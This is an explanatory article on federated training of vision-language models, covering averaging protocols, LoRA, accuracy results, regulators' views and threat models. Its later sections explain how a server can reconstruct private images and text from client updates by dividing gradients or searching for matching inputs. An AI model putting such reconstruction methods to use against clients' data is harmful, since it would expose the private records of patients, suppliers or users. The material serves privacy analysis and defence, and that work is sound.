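# Federated learning for large vision-language models: what keeping user data local does and does not guarantee about privacy

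## What federated learning keeps local and whom it protects against

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients. Each client uses its own data to compute an update to the model and sends that update to a central server, which combines the updates from all the clients. The data itself stays with the client. Researchers at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). They wanted to improve phone keyboards and photo apps with what people type and photograph, without copying it to a data centre. Hospitals and banks have since adopted the method, and researchers now apply it to vision-language models, which process images and text together. How much privacy it gives depends on what leaves the client and who sees it.

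### One round of training

Companies that want software to read the invoices they receive often cannot pool these documents to train it, because a single invoice may carry the buyer's identity, phone numbers, amounts and bank account details. Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues (2024), in *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*, simulated this situation with real invoices and ten clients. Their model, VT5, is a vision-language model that generates an answer from a question, the text on the page with its position, and an encoded image of the page. The dataset comes from *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (2023), which gives each client invoices from a different set of suppliers, because real companies also deal with different suppliers.

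In each round, the server picks two of the ten clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains its copy on its own invoices, using questions with known answers, and sends back the changes to the model. The server averages these changes into a new shared model, and the next round begins. No step requires an invoice to leave its client. In the competition's baseline, each transfer was 1.12 GB, and ten rounds totaled 44.66 GB. The resulting model reached 77.41% accuracy on the validation questions.

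### The arithmetic of an update

A model's parameters, written together as $w$, are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The loss measures how wrong the output is on an example. If an invoice totals 450 and the model puts most of its probability on 540, the loss is high, and it falls as probability moves to 450. The gradient lists how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, $\eta$, scales the step.

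McMahan and colleagues gave two ways of spreading this work over clients. In FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client $k$ computes one gradient $g_k$, averaged over its $n_k$ examples, at the current shared model $w_t$. The server then takes a single step:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples across all clients in the round, so clients with more data get more weight. Suppose one client has 300 examples and a gradient of 0.2 for some parameter, while another has 100 examples and a gradient of −0.4. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter drops by 0.005. The server needs only the average for this update, but in the plain protocol it receives each client's gradient separately.

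A client can also take the step itself and return the resulting model, $w^k_{t+1} = w_t - \eta g_k$. The average of these models is the same $w_{t+1}$. This changes nothing for privacy, since a server that knows $\eta$ can subtract and divide to get $g_k$ back. But it leads to the other method, FedAvg (federated averaging), in which each client takes many steps before it reports. The client splits its data into batches of $B$ examples and, for each batch $b$, applies

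$$w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta \nabla \ell(w^k; b)$$

where $\nabla \ell(w^k; b)$ is the gradient of the loss on that batch. It goes through its whole dataset $E$ times, and the server then averages the clients' models:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

A client that makes five passes over 600 examples in batches of 10 takes 300 steps per round. If each client makes only one pass, with all its data in a single batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

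The extra local work saves bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 MB per second or less. At 1 MB per second, one 1.12 GB update to the invoice model would take almost 19 minutes. In their experiments, on image-only and text-only models, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised gradient descent. They also found that averaging two digit-recognition models produced a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a lower loss on the full training set than either original. This is why FedAvg's server sends every client in a round the same starting model.

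### Phones and institutions

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) distinguishes cross-device training, on phones and similar hardware, from cross-silo training, among organisations. A typical cross-device system draws on a million or more devices and selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round. Phones may take part only when they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. At least 5% of the selected devices drop out, and most devices contribute to a given model only once. Cross-silo training usually involves 2 to 100 clients, which are almost always available and can join every round. In *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, Boutros (2026) explains why medical records are the classic case. The total number of patients may be large, but many separate health systems hold their records.

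"Local" means different things in the two settings. Photos on a phone stay with the person who took them, but scans in a hospital stay with the hospital, and the patient does not take part in the protocol. In the invoice federation, the clients are the companies that receive invoices, but Tobaben and colleagues set out to protect the information of the suppliers who issued them.

Phones and institutions also differ in the size of model they can train. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for Google's phone-based training at about 10 to 20 million parameters. It describes models with billions of parameters as out of reach, even with methods that train only a small part of a model. The 1.12 GB update in the invoice competition holds about 280 million parameters if each takes four bytes, so a federation of this kind suits institutions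 with their own servers much better than phones.

### What the operator does not hold

The one firm guarantee of keeping data local is that the server's operator never receives the raw images and documents. The operator therefore has no central store of them for an intruder to copy or a court to demand, and it cannot later use them for something else. This guarantee assumes that the client software does what the operator claims. Daly and colleagues describe checking this on phones as possible but difficult.

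European regulators value these properties. *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) is a joint paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and Spain's data protection agency. It is a technical description, not an official policy position. The paper notes that without central storage, a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data. It also predicts that organisations will keep better control over who uses personal data and for what, making unlawful re-use easier to avoid, and that consent will become simpler to manage.

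According to the same paper, federated learning does not reduce the amount of personal data that clients process locally, and data protection law still applies to that processing. Every client now has to be secure, but phone owners generally lack the security expertise and resources of an organisation. An intruder can attack the weakest client instead of a data centre, though they would get less data.

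McMahan and colleagues also claimed that an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it and will generally contain much less. The first part follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that computing on data cannot add information about that data. But the theorem still allows an update to contain as much information as the raw data, and how much it does contain depends on the model and the data. Their footnote gives an unfavourable example, a simple text model whose non-zero gradient entries reveal every word the user has typed.

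### Minimisation without anonymisation

Daly and colleagues, all at Google, argue that federated systems should follow four privacy principles. Users should be able to see and control how a system uses their data, and outsiders should be able to verify its privacy claims. The other two principles are data minimisation, which limits what each party can see while the computation runs, and anonymisation, which limits what the results reveal. Under anonymisation, a released model should not vary significantly with whether any particular user's data went into it.

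Keeping data local serves data minimisation but not anonymisation. In FedSGD, when every client takes part, the weighted average of their gradients equals the gradient on the pooled data, so the server takes the same step it would have taken with all the invoices on its own disk. Given the same starting point, the finished model is also the same, apart from rounding. A user who could extract a supplier's account number from the centrally trained model could therefore extract it from the federated one. FedAvg breaks the exact equality, but its update rule does not limit how much the model retains about one invoice.

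*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that basic federated learning can bring significant practical improvements over centralising data but offers "no formal guarantee of privacy". Daly and colleagues likewise list no formal anonymisation for the systems of 2017 to 2020. Later systems added secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases.

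Google's researchers have also changed what they mean by "federated learning". The 2019 definition required that each client's raw data be "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". The 2024 definition drops that condition and holds instead that a complete system should give clients full control over their data, which computations may use it, and the anonymisation properties of those computations. Daly and colleagues proposed this definition together with a design in which phones upload encrypted data to shielded hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since put such a system into production. The label "federated learning" therefore no longer establishes even that the data stays on the device, and Daly and colleagues say it was never enough to describe a system's privacy properties.

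Regulators make a similar distinction. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office states that federated learning does not prevent personal information from being shared through the output (*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning*, a 2024 guest post on the government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit blog). In its paper, the EDPS cautions against assuming that either the updates or the finished model is anonymous, and asks for a technical and legal analysis of each case. It expects reconstructing training data from updates to be complicated, to work for only a fraction of the data, and perhaps to be impossible in most cases. It gives no figures to support this, and the success of reconstruction varies a great deal with the training set-up.

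Whether data is anonymous under EU law may also depend on who holds it. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. On that approach, an update could be personal data for a server that can invert it but anonymous for a party that cannot.

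### Five adversaries

A federated system can offer strong protection against one adversary and none against another, so security researchers specify the adversary and list what it can see and do.

A network eavesdropper is the easiest adversary to defend against. *MedHE* (2025), a design for hospitals, describes one that can read all traffic between clients and server, for example through a compromised router, but cannot alter it. Ordinary transport encryption, the kind that protects web traffic, limits the eavesdropper to seeing the timing and size of messages. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) assumes such encryption. Keeping data local adds little protection here, because encryption would hide raw files in transit just as well.

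An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In the plain protocol, these messages are the individual updates. The server also knows the model it sent out and usually the training settings. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats an honest-but-curious server as the assumption behind most deployed systems. Daly and colleagues define this adversary concretely as an attacker who can store and analyse everything the server receives but cannot deploy new code on the server. Most research on reconstructing images and text from updates concerns this adversary.

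A malicious server departs from the protocol. In *No More Guessing* (2026), the server changes the parameters of the model it sends out so that the clients' updates reveal more, and the clients train on the model without checking it. The server cannot alter the model's architecture in that paper's setup, although in some earlier attacks it can add layers. Clients that do check may be able to notice the manipulation. Earlier work cited in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* found that it introduces anomalies, which clients can detect by inspecting the model or the gradients.

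Other clients see less than the server, but sometimes only slightly less. A client receives the shared model in each round it joins and can compare successive versions. In the invoice federation, with two clients per round, the new model is a weighted average of two models, and each client knows one of them. If a client also knows the weights and the server selects it again for the next round, it can subtract its own part and recover the other company's model exactly. With a hundred clients in the round, the same subtraction would yield only a mixture of the other 99. The CKKS paper treats clients as honest because regulated organisations have little incentive to misbehave. That is plausible for tampering, which someone may notice, but less so for analysing a legitimately received model, which leaves no trace.

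Users of the finished model never see a training update. Some can only query the model and read its answers, while others have its parameters, for instance because it runs on a phone they have broken into. Users are potentially by far the largest group, since a model from cross-device training may go to hundreds of millions of devices. Keeping the training data local does not remove what the model they receive has learned from that data. The operator's engineers may see more than users do, such as intermediate versions of the model from several training runs.

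## How a vision-language model is trained across many clients

The parts of the model that a client trains determine what it sends to the server. Many vision-language models have several billion parameters, far more than the invoice model VT5, so clients usually train a small part and leave the rest unchanged. Two designs are common. In a contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, one network processes images and another processes text, and training makes their outputs similar for matching images and captions. In a LLaVA-type model, an image network passes its output to a language model, which writes an answer.

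### From an invoice and a question to a loss

Both designs start by turning their input into vectors, or lists of numbers. For text, the model splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. For an image, the model cuts the picture into square patches and multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get the patch's embedding. This embedding doesn't include the patch's position in the picture, so the model adds a positional embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid.

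Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA from CLIP's image encoder, a connector and the language model Vicuna. A client might train the later version, LLaVA-1.5, on a scanned invoice, the question "What is the total?" and the answer "450". The encoder takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), and cuts them into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. It outputs one vector of 1,024 numbers per patch, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). Vicuna's 7-billion-parameter version works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the connector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector to that length. The language model then receives the 576 converted vectors and the embedded question as one sequence, and predicts the answer token by token.

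The loss counts only the answer tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

If "450" consists of two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.8, or about 0.92. The gradient depends on the image and the question because the probability of the answer does, even though no term in the loss measures how well the model predicts either one.

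A contrastive model has no answer to predict. Its two encoders each produce one vector for a whole image or caption, scaled to length 1, and the dot product of two such vectors measures their similarity. For a batch $B$ of pairs with image vectors $x_i$ and caption vectors $y_i$, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's loss as

$$-\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

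The first term is small when image $i$ is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second compares caption $i$ with the images in the same way. The factor $t$ sharpens the differences. With $t$ = 1/0.07, a common setting, if an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.23 to the only other caption, the correct match gets a probability of 0.73. Mismatched pairs are called negatives. In SigLIP, the alternative that Zhai and colleagues proposed, the model decides separately whether each image and caption match. This removes the sums over the batch, but training still needs negatives.

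### What clients train and upload

When a client trains every parameter, its update covers the whole model, including the word-embedding table and the layer that embeds image patches. At two bytes per parameter, an update to a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 GB, which would take almost four hours to upload at 1 MB per second.

The alternative is to freeze most of the model. Each client downloads the frozen part once, and clients and the server exchange only the trained part in each round. In a LLaVA-type model, the connector is a natural part to train. Liu and colleagues first trained the connector alone on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then trained it together with the language model, keeping the image encoder frozen throughout. In *A Step Toward Federated Pretraining of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the first of these stages across clients, so each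 client sends only the connector. A two-layer connector that maps 1,024-dimensional image features to 4,096 dimensions has about 21 million parameters, or 42 MB at two bytes each.

Clients can also add new parts to the model, such as adapters or soft prompts, and train only those. Adapters are small layers inserted between the existing ones, and the update consists of their weights. *Federated Large Language Models* (2024) lists one such method for vision-language tasks, FedDAT. Soft prompts are learned vectors that the model processes alongside the real tokens but that correspond to no word. Sixteen vectors of 4,096 numbers each make an update of 65,536 numbers, about 131 KB.

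Clients send the smallest updates when they train only a final classifier, the layer that turns an image's embedding into a score for each class. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, did this with an image-only model that recognises sketches. Clients sent 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters, about 1/76 of a full update. A small update can still reveal private data, and here the server could work out which classes of sketch a client had trained on.

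### The arithmetic of LoRA

Most federated work on large vision-language models uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, beside it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets how thin the two matrices are, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. $B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from the original model.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million parameters. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 parameters, 128 times fewer. Their product is the same size as the full matrix, but each of its rows is a weighted sum of the 16 rows of $A$. Adapting two such matrices in each of a language model's 32 layers takes 64 pairs, or 8.4 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the update is about 17 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model.

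The size of each update depends on the rank and on how many matrices the clients adapt. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.13 MB per round for BiomedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. *FedGUI* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 84 MB for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, compared with 16.5 GB for the full model. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning…* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a higher rank, 64, on π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, and reduced each update from 7.24 GB to 0.24 GB.

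LoRA saves less in other respects. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, it needed more rounds than full training, roughly 20 more for π0.5 and 100 more for a smaller model, SmolVLA. Each extra round gives the server another update to analyze. The client also still has to run the whole model, and in Wang and colleagues' tests, training Qwen2-VL-7B took 21.6 GB of graphics memory and 18 minutes per round.

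They suggest that 2-billion-parameter models would fit on phones with 16 GB of memory, but training one took 14.5 GB in the same tests, which would leave very little for anything else. In *FedMLLM*, Xu, Shu and colleagues (2024) judged that federated training on phones was not yet feasible, even with a model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. Both judgements concern models far larger than the practical limit Daly and colleagues gave for training on phones.

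Clients need less memory if they train with a compressed copy of the model. In *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* (2026), ten simulated clients trained adapters on compressed versions of LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The resulting server model correctly answered 71.8% of the school science questions in ScienceQA, compared with 66.2% for the full model before federated training.

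### Too few negatives and missing images

Contrastive training benefits from large batches because the model can then compare each image with many mismatched captions, called negatives. Zhai and colleagues found that performance levelled off at about 32,000 pairs per batch, and that their sigmoid loss clearly beat CLIP's loss below 16,000. Poudel and colleagues' clients used batches of 32, so each image had 31 negatives, all from the same client's data. Clients could share negatives, but they would then have to send out vectors describing private images.

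A hospital's negatives may also be wrong. Two healthy chest X-rays can both have the caption "no findings", yet the loss treats each caption as a mismatch for the other image and pushes them apart. Poudel and colleagues measured how often captions in a batch matched, and found that this did not explain which clients trained poor models. The CheXpert dataset had the lowest rate, 0.33, but produced the weakest model, while two other datasets had rates of at least 0.77 and produced better models. The comparison covers only four datasets, which also differ in label quality and size, so it does not show that false negatives are harmless.

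Some clients have only images or only text. A client with images but no captions cannot compute a contrastive loss. In a LLaVA-type model, a client with only text can train the language model but not the connector, because its examples never pass through the connector.

Xu and colleagues simulated this with ten clients and a LLaVA-type model, MiniCPM-V, that classified social media posts about natural disasters. When every client had both images and text, the model scored about 61 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false classifications. It scored 59 with seven image-only and three text-only clients, and 49 with three image-only and seven text-only clients. The untrained model scored 24.

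Training on mismatched medical data, one collection of text and another of images, lowered the model's accuracy on questions from a third collection from 65% to between 56% and 59%. Models trained on a single client's data also got worse on the third collection, so averaging across clients cannot be the only cause.

### Averaging the two LoRA matrices

In federated averaging, the server averages the clients' parameters in order to average what they learned. This fails with LoRA, because the change to the model is the product of two matrices, $B$ and $A$. For example, if the matrices were single numbers, one client might have $B = 2$ and $A = 1$ while another has $B = -2$ and $A = -1$. Both would have learned the same change, 2. But the two values of $B$ average to 0, as do the two values of $A$, so the server would end up with no change.

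To address this problem, Poudel and colleagues used FlexLoRA, which multiplies each client's $A$ and $B$ before averaging the products. The average of four rank-8 products can have a rank of up to 32, so the server uses singular value decomposition to find the closest rank-8 matrix, then splits it into a new $A$ and $B$. In their experiment, the rank-8 matrix kept on average 94.6% of the averaged change, as measured by its singular values.

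They compared the methods by training four clients separately on chest X-rays and merging the results once. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks an image with a given finding above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Averaging $A$ and $B$ separately gave 0.684, no better than BiomedCLIP without this training (0.687), while averaging their products gave 0.781.

This may overstate the problem for ordinary federated learning, where clients start every round from the same $A$ and $B$ and have less time to drift apart. Poudel and colleagues did not test separate averaging over several rounds, although Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FedRand*, describe separate averaging as the standard method for federated LoRA. In their variant, each client sends one of the two matrices, chosen at random, and keeps the other so that the server cannot rebuild the client's model.

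Averaging the products also makes it harder to hide individual updates. The server needs each client's $A$ and $B$ to multiply them, but secure aggregation would reveal only the sum of all the $A$s and the sum of all the $B$s. Clients could send the finished products instead, since the server needs only their sum, but for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 that means uploading 16.8 million numbers rather than 131,072. Alternatively, all clients could use the same fixed $A$ and train only $B$. The average of the products is then exactly the average $B$ times $A$, but the update is less flexible.

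### Accuracy compared with training on pooled data

Nearly all the evidence on accuracy comes from simulations, in which researchers divide public datasets among clients that exist only in software. Poudel and colleagues used four X-ray collections from the United States, Vietnam and Spain, but they held all four themselves and trained on a single accelerator. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they used public datasets instead of private data from a live federation, which would be difficult to obtain and release. Only Duan and colleagues went further, collecting demonstrations on real robot arms at two or three separate sites, though this was still a research experiment and not a deployment.

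The broadest comparison is *FedVLMBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained a LLaVA-type model with a 3-billion-parameter language model on several tasks. The table compares these and other results with those of a model trained on all the data in one place.

| Study | Model | Clients | Task | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaVA type | 3, simulated | Questions about medical images (accuracy) | 82.3% | 84.3% |
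| Zheng and colleagues | LLaVA type | up to 30, simulated | Classifying aircraft, data spread evenly (accuracy) | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | LLaVA type | up to 30, simulated | Classifying aircraft, data spread unevenly (accuracy) | 60.3% | 76.4% |
| Poudel and colleagues | BiomedCLIP | 4, simulated | Findings in chest X-rays (AUC) | 0.802 | 0.812 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 15, simulated | Choosing the next action from a screenshot (success rate) | 45.1% | 54.0% |
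| Duan and colleagues | π0.5 | 8, simulated | 40 robot tasks (success rate) | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Duan and colleagues | π0.5 | 2 physical sites | Stacking cubes (success rate) | 55.0% | 70.8% |
| Duan and colleagues | π0.5 | 3 physical sites | Stacking cubes (success rate) | 43.3% | 67.8% |

Some of these comparisons are slightly uneven. Poudel and colleagues ran each configuration only once and gave the pooled model a different training schedule. For their simulations, Duan and colleagues reported the best score from any round they evaluated, which favours the federated models.

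How much federated training reduces accuracy depends partly on the task. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, uneven data had almost no effect on accuracy for medical questions, which was 82.7%, but greatly reduced it for aircraft classification. They also tested Show-o, which converts images directly into tokens without a separate encoder and connector. Its accuracy on aircraft fell even further, from 72.1% with even data to 49.3% with uneven data.

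The best part of the model to train also varies. On the medical questions, LoRA on the language model did better than training the connector (80.6% against 78.3%), but on aircraft with evenly spread data, training the connector did better (72.4% against 64.7%). Training both together was best on the medical questions and about as good as training the connector alone on the aircraft.

Pretraining also affects how much performance a model loses in federated training. In Duan and colleagues' simulations, GR00T N1.7, which has about 3 billion parameters, scored 96.75% when trained on pooled data and 91% when trained in the federation, while SmolVLA fell from 90% to 75.25%. The researchers attribute the difference to SmolVLA's much smaller pretraining dataset. Its clients' models have to move further from the shared starting point, so averaging them produces a worse model. LoRA also reduced SmolVLA's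 federated score the most, to 55.25%, while π0.5's score did not fall.

For a client that cannot pool its data, the alternative to federated training is training alone. Wang and colleagues' separately trained models averaged 30.6%, compared with 45.1% under federated training. Poudel and colleagues' best single-client model averaged 0.776 across the four X-ray collections, compared with 0.802 for the federated model. However, the federated model did worse than the Spanish client's own model on that client's images.

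Plain federated averaging does not always improve on training each client separately. Xiong and colleagues divided captioned web images among five clients by visual similarity and trained only the connector. On MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, federated averaging scored 20.5 and separate training scored 26.9. On a test of whether the model describes objects that are not in the picture, averaging scored higher, at 74.3 to 60.9. Their own aggregation method beat separate training on both tests, but they did not compare it with training on pooled data.

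Researchers also disagree about how the server should combine updates. Wang and colleagues got their 45.1% with FedAdam, which adjusts the server's step size for each parameter, but only 37.1% with federated averaging. Xu and colleagues left averaging out of their main comparison because it converged poorly. Yet averaging was the best of the three methods Duan and colleagues tested on π0.5, and usually the best in Zheng and colleagues' single-task experiments.

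The robot experiments suggest that simulations can make federation look easier than it is. The same model that matched pooled training in simulation fell 15.8 points behind it with two physical sites and 24.5 points behind with three. The simulated clients had different tasks but shared one virtual robot. The physical sites all used the same model of arm, but the arms were calibrated so differently that the recorded wrist positions at two of the sites did not overlap. The federated model usually reached for the correct cube, then failed to grip it firmly or place it accurately.

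## Why a model update contains information about the data

To reduce its error on an example, a model has to change in a way that depends on that example. In most layers, the gradient is the layer's input multiplied by a set of error values. A server that receives the gradient can sometimes recover the input with a single division. When that fails, the server can search for an input that produces the same gradient.

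### Recovering an input by division

Much of a neural network consists of linear layers, also called fully connected layers. Such a layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of constants $b$, called the bias:

$$z = Wx + b$$

The error signal $d$ lists how the loss would change if each entry of the output $z$ changed slightly. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by adding $W_{ij}x_j$ to the output $z_i$, so its gradient is $d_i x_j$. The bias $b_i$ adds directly to $z_i$, so its gradient is just $d_i$. For the whole layer,

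$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = d\,x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = d$$

Suppose the private input is $x = (2, 5, 1)$ and the error signal is $d = (0.5, -0.2)$. The client then sends

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2.5 & 0.5 \\ -0.4 & -1 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

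Dividing the first row by 0.5 gives (2, 5, 1), and so does dividing the second row by −0.2. The server doesn't need the weights for this.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inverting Gradients* that this works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, as long as $d$ has a nonzero entry. If the network contains only such layers, the server can recover the original input. In other networks, $x$ may be an intermediate vector that earlier layers computed from the image or text. If a layer has no bias, each row of its gradient is still a multiple of $x$, so the server learns everything about $x$ except its scale.

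### Batches and rank

Clients usually compute a gradient over several examples at once. Suppose the batch also contains $x' = (4, 1, 3)$, with error signal $d' = (0.5, 0.6)$. The two gradients add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 2 \\ 2 & -0.4 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } W, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{for } b$$

Averaging instead of adding would halve both and leave their ratios unchanged. Now the first row divided by its bias gradient gives (3, 3, 2), the midpoint of the two inputs. The second gives (5, −1, 4), which is 1.5 times the second input minus half the first. Neither result is a private input. Both lie on the straight line through the two inputs, so the server can determine that line but not where the inputs are on it.

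With several examples, the weight gradient is a sum of one product $d\,x^\top$ per example, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most the number of examples. When there are far fewer examples than the layer has input dimensions, the gradient restricts the inputs to a small part of the space of possible vectors. Once there are as many examples as input dimensions, the gradient can have full rank and no longer restricts the inputs in this way.

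Under some conditions the server can separate the mixture completely. *SPEAR* (2024) describes an attack on networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. At the start of training, ReLU makes about half the entries of the error signals zero. The attacker can recognize a correct separation of the examples because these zeros reappear, which almost never happens with a wrong one. The attack recovered batches of up to about 25 photographs exactly, in around a minute per batch. It applies to image-only, fully connected networks, and its running time grows exponentially with the batch size.

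Vision-language models such as LLaVA use transformers, networks that pass every token through the same linear layers, so each token counts as a separate example. An invoice with 576 image patches and a short question and answer forms a batch of about 600. LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter language model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so six such invoices would have fewer tokens than the layer's width, but seven could exceed it. *DAGER* (2024) exploits the gradient's low rank in text-only models. It checks which words in the vocabulary fit the gradient and can recover whole batches of text exactly. Image patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so the server has no similar list to check.

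### What LoRA exposes

With LoRA, the layer computes $(W_0 + sBA)x$, where $s = \alpha/r$, and the client trains only $A$ and $B$. The derivation in *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) gives their gradients, which for one input are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = s\,d\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = s\,B^\top d\,x^\top$$

$B$ normally starts at zero, which makes the first gradient of $A$ zero as well. The input then appears only in the gradient of $B$, as the $r$ numbers $Ax$. Take rank 2 and

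$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inputs (2, 5, 1), (4, 3, 0) and (0, 7, 2) all give $Ax = (4, 3)$, so the server cannot tell from $Ax$ which one the client used. In a layer that takes 4,096 numbers as input, LoRA at rank 16 reduces them to 16. If the client trains no bias, the server can recover even those 16 numbers only up to a common factor. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) derives the first step for a whole batch, and there too the inputs appear only after multiplication by $A$.

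This protection lasts for one step, because that step makes $B$ nonzero. Suppose that

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $d = (0.5, -0.2)$ as before, $B^\top d = (0.1, -0.1)$. Without the constant $s$, the gradient of $A$ has the rows (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and (−0.2, −0.5, −0.1), both multiples of the private input. A client that takes several local steps therefore begins to expose its inputs this way in the first round, and in later rounds $B$ is already nonzero at the start.

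*Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) notes that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA, starts with both matrices nonzero, so the first gradient of $A$ need not be zero. If all clients instead share a fixed $A$ and train only $B$, they never send a gradient of $A$, and each adapted layer's input reaches the server only as $Ax$.

Low rank also makes mixtures harder to separate. The gradient of $A$ has only $r$ rows, so with 600 tokens at rank 16, the server gets 16 mixtures of 600 vectors. According to *MineGrad* (2026), the DAGER attack works on LoRA only if the number of tokens in the batch is no greater than the rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. DAGER's own LoRA experiment used a rank of 256.

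But a client usually adapts many matrices, and each contributes its own mixtures. The LoRA update described earlier, with 64 pairs of matrices, contains 8.4 million numbers, while a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels contains only 338,688. A small update can therefore carry a lot of information, though these counts don't prove that the server can recover the image, since many of the numbers may be redundant. Training fewer parameters weakens the signal, but *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found in tests on image-only vision transformers that lowering the rank did not by itself prevent reconstruction.

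### Gradient inversion as a search

Image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, and batches and LoRA also get in the way of simple division. An honest-but-curious server can still reconstruct data by trial and error, because it knows the model's parameters $w$ and has the client's gradient $g$. It proceeds as follows:

1. It makes up an input $x'$, usually random noise, and a label $y'$.
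2. It computes the gradient that the model would produce for them.
3. It measures the distance $D$ between this gradient and $g$.
4. It adjusts $x'$ slightly to reduce the distance, then returns to step 2.

Written as a formula, the server looks for

$$\hat{x}, \hat{y} = \arg\min_{x',\,y'} D\big(\nabla_w \ell(w; x', y'),\; g\big)$$

The attack keeps the model fixed and adjusts made-up data, the reverse of ordinary training. For a FedAvg update, the server imitates the client's local steps on the made-up data and compares the total change in the parameters with the client's update.

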